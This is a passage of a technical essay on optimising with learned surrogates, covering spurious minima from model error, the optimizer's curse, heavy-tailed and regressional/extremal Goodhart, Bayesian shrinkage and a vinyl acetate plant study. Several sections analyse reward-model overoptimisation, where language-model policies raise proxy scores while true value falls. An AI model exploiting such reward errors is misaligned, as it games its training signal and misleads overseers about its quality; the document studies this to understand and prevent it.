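The average number of minima comes from adding up, over all points $x$, how likely the surrogate is to have a minimum there. The surrogate is level at $x$ if the error's slope happens to equal $-\mu x$. For this kind of error, the slope at a point is independent of the curvature at the same point, so the sum splits into two factors:

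$$\text{average number of minima} = \frac{1}{\mu^N}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\det(\mu I + H)\;\text{if all curvatures are positive, otherwise } 0\right]$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the error, and the determinant is the product of the surrogate's curvatures along its $N$ principal directions. Stationary points with any negative curvature are saddles or maxima, so they add nothing to the count. On a very steep bowl, the determinant is close to $\mu^N$, so the two factors cancel and there is one minimum.

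The factor $1/\mu^N$ is the many-variable version of the limit $|x| \le 0.2/m$. Halving the bowl's curvature doubles the greatest distance at which the error's slope can cancel the bowl's, so with $N$ variables it multiplies the volume in which minima can occur by $2^N$. The other factor has the opposite effect, because the surface at a level point is less likely to curve upwards in every direction when the bowl is shallow.

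Which factor wins depends on a critical curvature $\mu_c$, which measures how sharply the error curves. Suppose that the errors have standard deviation $a$ and that the covariance between errors at two points a distance $r$ apart is $a^2\exp(-r^2/2L^2)$, so that $L$ is roughly the distance over which the error changes. The definition of $\mu_c$ then gives:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,a}{L^2}$$

If $\mu$ is above $\mu_c$ and $N$ is large, the surrogate has one minimum on average. If $\mu$ is below $\mu_c$, the average number grows roughly as $\exp(N\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is called the complexity:

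$$\Sigma = -\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu_c} - \frac{\mu^2}{2\mu_c^2} + \frac{2\mu}{\mu_c} - \frac32$$

At half the critical curvature, $\Sigma = 0.693 - 0.125 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.068$. For $N = 100$ that gives $e^{6.8}$, or about 900 minima. But 100 variables are too few for this formula to be accurate by itself. Fyodorov and Nadal also derived smaller terms in the exponent, the largest of which is $\sqrt N\,\frac{4\sqrt2}{3}(1-\mu/\mu_c)^{3/2}$. In this case it equals 6.7, almost as much as the main term. Including all of the terms raises the estimates considerably:

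| $\mu/\mu_c$ | Complexity $\Sigma$ | Average number of minima for $N = 100$, main term only | With the smaller terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 900 | 270,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.355 | $3\times10^{15}$ | $8\times10^{19}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | $2\times10^{43}$ | $2\times10^{49}$ |

The number rises slowly at first. *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory* (Fyodorov, 2013) shows that the average number at the critical curvature is two. The transition spans a range of $\mu/\mu_c$ about $N^{-1/3}$ wide, which is 0.22 for 100 variables, so the threshold is not very sharp in problems of this size.

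The critical curvature $\mu_c$ also rises with the number of variables. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and change over a distance of 0.05, much like the sine ripple. With 100 variables, $\mu_c$ is $10 \times 0.01/0.0025 = 40$. A bowl with a curvature of 10, which had a single minimum in the one-variable example, is at a quarter of this value and has about $10^{20}$ minima on average. Whether a region counts as flat therefore depends on the errors and the number of variables.

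*High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) calls a function rugged if its number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables, and expects finding the global minimum of such a function to be slow. Saddles are even more common than minima. At half the critical curvature, the exponential growth rate is 0.318 per variable for stationary points of all kinds and 0.068 for minima. At least one direction leads downhill from a saddle, so a saddle normally slows a search without ending it.

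### How far the random model applies

The figures in the table are averages. Ros and Fyodorov (2022), in *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm*, warn that a few random functions with extremely many minima can make the average much larger than the typical number. A typical surrogate could therefore have far fewer minima than these averages.

The errors of real surrogates also violate the model's assumptions that errors are stationary, isotropic and independent of the true objective. Real errors are usually small near the training data and larger in the gaps. They also vary with direction, since the training data usually cover some directions better than others. And they can depend on the objective itself. In *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, for instance, the leftover error came from the high-frequency part of the function the network was trying to fit.

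Some of these departures matter less than others. Fyodorov shows that if stretching the axes makes an error isotropic, the average number of minima in the error alone changes only by a constant factor that depends on the stretching. The shape of the true objective is probably a bigger problem. The model's bowl is equally shallow in all $N$ directions, but a valley in the true objective may be shallow in two or three directions and steep in the rest. The steep directions would add few artificial minima, so the number of shallow directions is presumably a better guide than $N$ to how many there are.

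So the model can't predict how many minima a particular neural surrogate has. The comparison between the curvature of the objective and the curvature of the error should still apply, as should the risk that a surrogate with many shallow directions can go from one minimum to a great many as the objective gets flatter.

### What a wrong stop costs

One could object that artificial minima in flat regions matter little, because one point there is nearly as good as another. The idea has a long history in decision research. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, described maxima as "inevitably quite flat", which would mean that a choice somewhat away from the best one loses little. Separating the value a search loses from its final distance from the true minimum helps show how far this objection goes.

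Studies of aircraft wing optimisation provide good evidence that the lost value can be tiny. They used aerodynamic simulations rather than a learned surrogate, but simulations have small numerical errors that can create artificial minima in the same way. *On the influence of optimization algorithm and initial design on wing aerodynamic shape optimization* found that searches from random starting shapes produced very similar wings, with drag values within 0.05% of each other. It concludes that the problem is largely bowl-shaped, apart from a very small flat region where numerical errors create several minima.

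Those searches lost almost no value and ended in nearly the same place, but a small loss in value doesn't guarantee a similar shape. In *Global Optimization of Multimodal Aerodynamic Optimization Benchmark Case* (2017), three runs came close to the theoretical minimum drag but produced substantially different wings, probably because many shapes can spread lift along the wing in the ideal way. A flat region like this may contain many equally good designs even without numerical error, so different answers alone are not evidence of artificial minima. *Multimodality in Aerodynamic Wing Design Optimization* (2019) traced the multiple minima in its own wing problems to inaccurate modelling, or found that practical design constraints could remove them.

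The objection fails when a region has a gentle slope but is large enough for the slope to add up. Go back to the one-variable bowl and suppose that the search must stay between −2 and 2. The most it can lose is then:

| Curvature $m$ | Farthest possible stop | Largest possible loss in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |

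On the steepest bowl, the search always ends close to the true minimum. On the shallowest, it can end anywhere in the region, but the bowl's height varies by only 0.002 there, so the objection is right that little value is lost. The largest loss occurs in between, where the bowl is just shallow enough for artificial minima to reach the edge of the region. In general, if the error's slope is at most $G$ and the edge is a distance $W$ from the true minimum, the loss is largest when the curvature is $G/W$, where it equals $GW/2$.

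With more variables, stopping at the wrong point causes a larger loss, because many small slope errors combine into a large one. In the random model with 100 variables, the typical length of the error's gradient is $\sqrt N a/L$, which is 2 for the errors described above. On the bowl with a curvature of 10, the average true value at a minimum of the surrogate is then $2^2/(2\times10) = 0.2$, or twenty times the standard deviation of the error. With one variable and a similar error, the loss on the same bowl was 0.0017. An actual search might do better than this average, which counts all minima equally, because searches may end more often at the lower minima.

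When an optimiser finds a good value at the wrong point, whether the error matters depends on the application. Berguin accepts that an unpolished surrogate may be accurate enough for many engineering problems, but gives airfoil design as an exception because the finished shape must be free of undulations. In density functional theory, researchers want to know the particle density at the minimum as well as the energy, so a search that returned nearly the right energy with the wrong density would be only partly useful.

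## Why the best-scoring candidate tends to be overrated

Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 candidate shapes with a surrogate and keeps the one with the best score. The chosen shape will usually be worse than its score suggests. A shape can come top because it is good or because the surrogate's error favours it, and usually both have helped the winner. This happens even though the procedure follows no slopes and so can't get trapped in a local minimum.

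Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Decision analysts rate options so that higher is better. To match them, write $v$ for a candidate's true value, which is minus the true objective, and $s$ for its score, which is minus the surrogate's prediction. Then

$$s = v + u, \qquad u = -e$$

where $u$ is the amount by which the surrogate overrates the candidate.

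### Three worthless options

Smith and Winkler's argument has three premises. There are $n$ options with fixed true values. The estimate of each option is unbiased, so it equals the true value on average. And the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. It follows that the estimate of the chosen option is, on average, at least as high as its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof, which compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best:

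$$s_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; s_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; s_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{best}}$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher score than the chosen one. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for the truly best option is unbiased, like all the others. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. If there is any chance of choosing the wrong option, the average disappointment is strictly positive.

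Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

Equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it will usually win on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, but a mistake in the simulation made the curse look too mild. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures:

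| Separation $\Delta$ | Disappointment in the 2006 paper | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them.

Selecting the option that looks best can account for much of the disappointment that follows. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 highway contracts in California, where the state usually accepted the lowest bid. The work cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids, an overrun of 11%. They estimate that about 24% of the overrun came from a general tendency to underbid, which leaves about three quarters to be explained by the selection of low bids. This estimate relies on a statistical model, because nobody observed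 what the losing bidders' projects would have cost.

Analysing only the chosen options can exaggerate the role of general bias. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, general bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard analysis of the chosen options attributed all of it to bias. An engineer who simulates only the final designs could make the same mistake and conclude that the surrogate is too optimistic everywhere.

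### Normal values and normal errors

Real candidates differ in true value, so selection also does some good. Suppose the true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors $u$ are independent of them and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. A trained surrogate's error is fixed at each point but varies across randomly drawn candidates, and the averages below are over such draws.

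Among candidates with the same score $s$, the average true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,s$$

When $\sigma = \tau$, this follows from symmetry. Value and error have the same distribution and add up to $s$, so each averages $s/2$.

Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. If $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ standard normal draws, then

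$$\text{average best score} = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\;m_n, \qquad \text{average true value of the winner} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\;m_n$$

For $n = 1000$, $m_n$ is 3.24. If both standard deviations are 1, the winner's score averages $1.414 \times 3.24 = 4.58$, and its true value averages half that, 2.29.

| Candidates $n$ | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best candidate | Regret |
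|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

The gap between score and true value widens as $n$ grows, but the true value keeps rising, by half as much as the score, so this is disappointment and not over-optimisation. The winner is still the best choice available, since the expected true value rises with the score. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, saying that the decisions aren't bad but the naive estimate of their value is too optimistic.

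### Heavy-tailed errors

In over-optimisation, selecting harder for high scores lowers the true value of the chosen candidate. This can happen only if, over some range of scores, candidates with higher scores are worse on average. That never occurs when true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, but this result depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make very large errors extremely rare.

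A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(u > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that strong selection can become useless when errors have such tails. They assume that:

- the errors are independent of the true values;
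- the true values have a finite average;
- the errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large;
- the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, so that $t^p\,P(v>t)/P(u>t)$ tends to 0 for some $p > 1$.

Then, as $t$ grows, the average true value of candidates that score at least $t$ approaches the average for all candidates, so in the limit selecting on the score is no better than picking at random.

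A small example shows rare errors taking over. Let true values be normal with standard deviation 1, and let the surrogate be exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000. It overrates the remaining one by at least 10, and the chance that such an error exceeds $x$ is $(10/x)^2$, so a quarter are above 20 and 1% are above 100. (The errors average 0.02. Subtracting that from every score would remove the bias without changing the ranking.)

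| Candidates $n$ | Chance that at least one has a large error | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 56 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 177 | 0.03 |

With up to about 100 candidates, picking the highest score mostly finds good ones. With 10,000, around ten have large errors, and the one with the largest error is selected almost regardless of its true value. As the number of candidates grows, the winning score keeps rising while the selected candidate's true value falls back towards 0, which is over-optimisation.

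Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by comparing the likelihood of different ways to reach a high score. When value and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a value of 0 and an error of 10. An extreme in either one is so improbable that a high score usually comes from both being moderately large. In the heavy-tailed example, a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a value of 0, but an error of 15 is only 3.4 times less likely than an error of 10, so a higher score nearly always comes from a larger error.

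El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several intermediate cases. Together with the results of Kwa and colleagues, they give this picture for errors that are independent of true values:

| Errors | True values | What happens to the true value as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Bounded | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
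| Power law | Bounded or normal | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Keeps rising |

A high correlation between score and true value doesn't rule out the decline. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model with bounded values and power-law errors, selection can start to do harm once the selected fraction falls to roughly $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation over all candidates. For $\rho = 0.99$, that is the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% without crossing this threshold would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

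A limit on KL divergence from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even if the errors depend on the true values. Suppose scores are at least 1 and exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, so that one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is 15 higher, but its divergence from the old policy is only 0.02. With normal scores of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least $15^2/2 = 112.5$.

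The theorem shows that such policies exist, though training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward would rule them out. They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. For one model, they also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.

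### Errors that depend on the true value

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed over-optimisation in language models. If reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value would keep rising with more optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, so the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

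If value and error are jointly normal, dependence changes only the slope of the relationship. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the average true value for high scores is proportional to the score, with slope

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + c}{\sigma^2+\tau^2+2c}$$

where $c$ is the covariance of value and error. They assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ it is −0.25, so each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. But such a surrogate would be harmful from the first bit of selection, and a test on random candidates would show that its scores were negatively correlated with the truth. The more dangerous pattern, in which the true value rises and then falls, can't occur in a jointly normal model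 because the relationship is a straight line.

It can occur with other kinds of dependence, even if errors are unbiased and have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. The surrogate is exact for any value outside the range −1 to 1, but inside that range its errors are normal with standard deviation 2. Candidates that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74. For those that score above 3, the average is only 0.34, because a mediocre candidate with a lucky error is far more common than a candidate truly worth 3. With even stronger selection the average climbs slowly towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre candidates, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors and eventually dominate. Either way, selection stops producing excellent candidates.)

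When errors depend on true values, selecting on the score can also give a worse average true value than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa note that this cannot happen if the two are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but the tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

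Lighter error tails do not always help. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, low-value candidates tend to have larger errors, and the true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types, two of which arise from selection alone.

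In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" uses normal noise in its simple model, which makes it the Gaussian case above. The paper describes the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates for which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose a design $x$ has true value $x - x^2/10$, and an engineer tests only designs between 0 and 1 and fits the line $x$. Within that range the line is off by at most 0.1. If the search can go up to 10, it will choose $x = 10$, which scores 10 but is worth 0. The best design, at $x = 5$, is worth 2.5. Another cause is a change in how the system or the instrument behaves, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above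 its design limit.

The heavy-tailed case doesn't fit neatly into either type. Thomas and Kwa treat it as regressional because the error is independent noise with the same distribution for every candidate. But its effect resembles extremal Goodhart, because the score is informative over the ordinary range and nearly useless at the top. For a learned surrogate, the distinction may depend on how much is known about the errors. If a network makes huge errors on one kind of unusual shape, someone who sees only the scores would take them for rare random noise, while someone who looks at the shapes would see a region where the model fails.

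An engineer can estimate the size of ordinary noise from any reasonable test set and allow for it, but a test set of 500 random candidates would miss the large errors in the heavy-tailed example 61% of the time. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that regressional Goodhart is the easiest type to beat, using Bayesian inference. They consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

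### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as evidence about the candidate's true value. Before seeing any scores, the decision maker chooses a probability distribution for the true values, called a prior. The decision maker also specifies how scores vary around the true values. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution for each candidate's true value, and the decision maker chooses the candidate with the highest posterior mean.

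A surrogate that returned the correct posterior mean would have no optimiser's curse. By definition, the posterior mean is the average true value given all the scores. Because the choice depends only on those scores, the chosen candidate's true value also equals its posterior mean on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming any particular distributions.

In the Gaussian case, the posterior mean is the score multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, which shrinks it towards the prior mean of 0. The best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.58, and halving that gives the correct 2.29. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the decision maker picks the same candidate but has a more realistic estimate of its value.

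Shrinkage can improve the choice itself when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest was 60. Anyone who trusted the labels would choose the box labelled 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

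The Gaussian formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true values of 30 candidates have standard deviation 1, and the errors in their scores have standard deviation 0.5 for half of them and 2 for the other half. The best-scoring of the 15 unreliable candidates has an average score of 3.88 and an average true value of 0.78, compared with 1.94 and 1.55 for the best-scoring of the 15 reliable ones. Shrinkage multiplies the unreliable scores by 0.2 and the reliable ones by 0.8, which usually reverses the ranking of these two candidates.

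In the heavy-tailed example, choosing by the correct posterior mean prevents over-optimisation. A score above about 6 almost certainly comes from a large error, so the decision maker would ignore candidates with such scores and choose the best of the rest. With 10,000 candidates, that choice would have an average true value of about 3.85, compared with 0.1 for the top scorer.

Ben-Haim raises a practical objection: "where do you get these pdf's?" The guarantee holds only if these probability distributions are right, a weakness that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also discusses. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 but the decision maker believes it is 2, the Gaussian formula multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an expected value of 3.67 but a true value of 2.29, so 60% of the original disappointment remains. A wrong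 assumption about tails can cause a much larger error. In the heavy-tailed example, a candidate that scores 50 is worth about 0.06 on average, but halving its score gives an estimate of 25.

Past decisions can help set the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for sets of experiments. It uses one parameter for the overall spread of true effects and another that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments. But a decision maker with few extreme candidates on record will still know little about errors at the extremes.

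The correction can also fail when an optimiser generates the candidates. Halving the score is right for the best of 1,000 random candidates, because a score of 4.58 among them usually reflects real quality as well as error. If an optimiser instead follows the surrogate's gradient to a design with the same score, it may have raised the score mainly by changing the design in ways that make the surrogate overestimate it, so the design could be worth much less than 2.29. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it changes the policy that produces the answers.

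In principle, a full posterior for the true objective at every point would remain valid however the optimiser searched, provided the search used no other information about the objective. Kriging computes such a posterior, and if its assumptions about the objective are correct, its mean prediction does not overrate the chosen candidate on average. A neural surrogate usually gives only a single fitted value at each point, so the engineer has to estimate its reliability separately.

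### Similar candidates share their errors

The calculations for $n$ candidates assume that their errors are independent. But a surrogate usually makes similar errors on similar designs, so the effective number of draws is smaller than $n$.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount, and the decision maker picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option on average. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time and the average error is zero. The average overestimate is largest when the errors are always opposite, because one estimate is then always too high.

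For $n$ equally good candidates with normal errors, let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. Each error then consists of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which candidate wins. Only the individual parts matter, and the average disappointment is

$$\tau\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$$

With 1,000 candidates, the disappointment is the same as from about 56 independent draws when $\rho = 0.5$, and the same as from only four when $\rho = 0.9$.

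The shared part of the error still affects the prediction's accuracy. At $\rho = 0.9$ it has a standard deviation of $0.95\,\tau$, so one trained surrogate may overrate all 1,000 candidates and another may underrate them all. These shared errors average out across many surrogates, but an engineer normally has just one.

The surrogate's errors are highly correlated between neighbouring designs and weakly correlated between distant ones. Scoring a thousand slight variations of one airfoil therefore adds far fewer independent draws than scoring a thousand very different airfoils. The effective number of draws depends mainly on how much of the design space the search covers, relative to the distance over which the surrogate's error changes. Adding design variables can increase this number enormously, because designs can then differ in more directions.

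A rough calculation suggests that selection among errors of ordinary size can't account for all the error Yang and colleagues saw in their airfoil searches. If the errors are normal with mean zero, their network's average test error of about 1 count implies a standard deviation of about 1.25 counts. Even if all 1,664 shapes in a search had been equally good and their errors independent, the largest error in a shape's favour would have averaged about 4.2 counts. Selection alone could therefore nearly explain the average error of 4.5 counts for one starting airfoil, but the larger errors for the other two suggest that the searches reached shapes on which the network was much less accurate than on the test set.

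## Why an accurate surrogate can still have the wrong optimum

Testing the surrogate on held-back examples and searching only within the range of the training data help to avoid such errors, but they don't guarantee that the surrogate's optimum is close to the true one. A test score averages the error over many points, whereas the position of the optimum depends on the error at a few points and on how the error changes between them.

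### A chemical plant with one optimum

In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) tested these precautions on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. A side reaction wastes some of the ethylene by turning it into carbon dioxide and water. The operator chooses three feed rates, the fraction of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. Small feeds produce little, but large feeds pass through the reactor too quickly to react fully. Recycling gas raises the yield but uses energy. Profit therefore peaks at an intermediate setting, at $292.87 a second. The true objective $f$ is the negative of the profit.

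The problem was meant to be easy. Searches on the simulated plant itself, from many starting points, found only this one optimum. Dake and colleagues also fixed a sixth setting, the fraction of liquid to recycle, because it created a flat direction. The curvature in the steepest remaining direction was 415 times that in the shallowest, which they consider well-conditioned. (At the Rosenbrock minimum the ratio is about 2,500.)

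The training data came from running the plant at 200 random settings, with 30% of the runs held back for validation. The feeds and recycle fractions varied by up to 30% either side of their best values, and the temperature by up to 10%. The search had the same limits, so every setting it tried was within the range of the data.

Dake and colleagues then trained two kinds of surrogate. The structured models keep the known mass balances and use neural networks only for the rates of the two reactions, which engineers seldom know from first principles. The black-box models use one network for the whole reactor. The team trained 20 versions of each of the six cases, starting from different initial weights.

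| Surrogate | Training data | Initial weights | Validation error | Profit at the settings it recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Reaction rates | Random | 0.7% | Almost no loss |
| Structured | Concentrations | Those from the first case | 1.5% | Almost no loss, but only occasionally |
| Structured | Concentrations | Random | 2.2% | Significant losses |
| Structured | Concentrations with 1% noise | Random | 2.2% | Worst loss just over 30% |
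| Black-box | Concentrations | Random | 4.8% | Larger losses than the structured models |
| Black-box | Concentrations with 1% noise | Random | 4.8% | Worst loss over 50% |

Validation errors are relative to the average concentrations. Only the surrogates trained on reaction rates reliably recovered the plant's optimum. The others had several false optima, so the recommended settings depended on where the search started. Dake and colleagues suggest that, with losses this large, a plant might earn more without this kind of optimisation.

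### Where the losses came from

Dake and colleagues tested whether uninformative data could explain the failure by running a control with the correct form of equation. They fitted a power law for each reaction, with nine unknown parameters in total, to about 0.25% of the data. Every fit had a single optimum. The profit loss was below 0.001% without noise and 1.28% with 1% noise. In the noisy fit, two of the estimated exponents were about 1.02 and 1.01 instead of 1.10, so moderately wrong parameters did little harm. A power law with positive exponents always rises with each concentration, so it cannot have the ripples that create artificial minima.

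The neural networks were flexible, and the concentration data did not constrain them tightly enough to determine the reaction rates. A concentration reflects the combined effect of both reactions over time, so networks with different reaction rates can fit the same concentrations. Dake and colleagues knew the true rates, so they could check the predicted ones. The predicted rates got steadily worse from the first case to the fourth, although plots of the predicted concentrations looked the same.

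The plant's low profit margin probably made these errors more harmful. Revenue at the optimum is about $3,940 a second, and profit is only 7.4% of that. A 2% error in the predicted output of vinyl acetate would change the predicted profit by $79 a second, or 27%. If that error varies from one setting to another, it can easily make a poor setting look like the best one.

The validation error was somewhat informative, since the surrogates with the lowest error recovered the optimum and those with the highest lost the most. But an engineer would not normally see the 0.7% figure, because industrial plants usually measure concentrations, not reaction rates. Nor could an engineer tell from an error of 2.2% alone that it was too large.

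In the second case, the networks started with weights that already gave the right optimum, but training on concentrations moved them away from it. Dake and colleagues attribute this drift to Adam, a standard training algorithm that takes each step without checking that it lowers the loss. They used Adam for the first 250 passes through the data and then switched to L-BFGS, which does check, but this only partly reversed the drift. A smaller learning rate reduced the drift, but that helps only if the right weights are already known.

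The drift is weaker evidence against test scores than it first appears, because the training algorithm failed to keep weights that fitted the data better. Training error was 0.07% before the drift and 0.4% after it. More thorough training might have avoided some of the false optima, although Dake and colleagues doubt that more passes would help, since the validation error had stopped falling.

The spread between the 20 networks did not reveal the problem either. For the structured models, the predicted concentrations were so close that the bands showing the spread were barely visible. But all 20 networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same data in the same batch order, so they could easily share errors.

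But the networks' recommended settings differed, so the earlier test of comparing minima across separately trained networks would have revealed a problem. A real plant can have several optima, so such differences would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the surrogate was bad.

### A small average error and a large regret

The same problem can arise without ripples, noise or a faulty training algorithm. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot training, cites Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the general point that a learned reward function with low prediction error can still lead to high regret.

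Suppose 99% of a policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a score of 1. Its average absolute error is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$ and its mean squared error is $0.01 \times 2^2 = 0.04$, so it looks accurate. But the bad answers have the highest scores, so best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the $n$ draws is bad, which happens 95% of the time for $n = 300$. The average true reward falls from −0.01 for a single draw to −0.95 for best-of-300.

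If only one answer in 10,000 is bad, the mean squared error is 0.0004. An optimiser then needs about 30,000 draws to return a bad answer 95% of the time, but the regret is just as large. So no positive limit on the average error can by itself rule out a regret of 1. The bad answers can also be within the data. In the first version, a test set of 500 answers would contain about five of them, but they wouldn't be apparent from the average error.

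Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove what else a guarantee requires. Their theorem covers training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, under these conditions:

- the number of possible answers is finite;
- training finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective;
- the test distribution $\rho$ gives some probability to every answer that the starting policy can produce.

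They measure a policy's quality by its average true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. In the notation used here, with $e$ for the prediction error, the shortfall from the best achievable quality satisfies:

$$\text{penalised regret} \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(e)$$

The variance appears instead of the mean squared error because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between any answer's probability under an optimised policy and its probability under $\rho$, where an optimised policy is one that is optimal for the surrogate, for the true reward, or for any weighted average of the two. If optimisation makes some answer 100 times more common than it was in the test, $C$ is at least 100.

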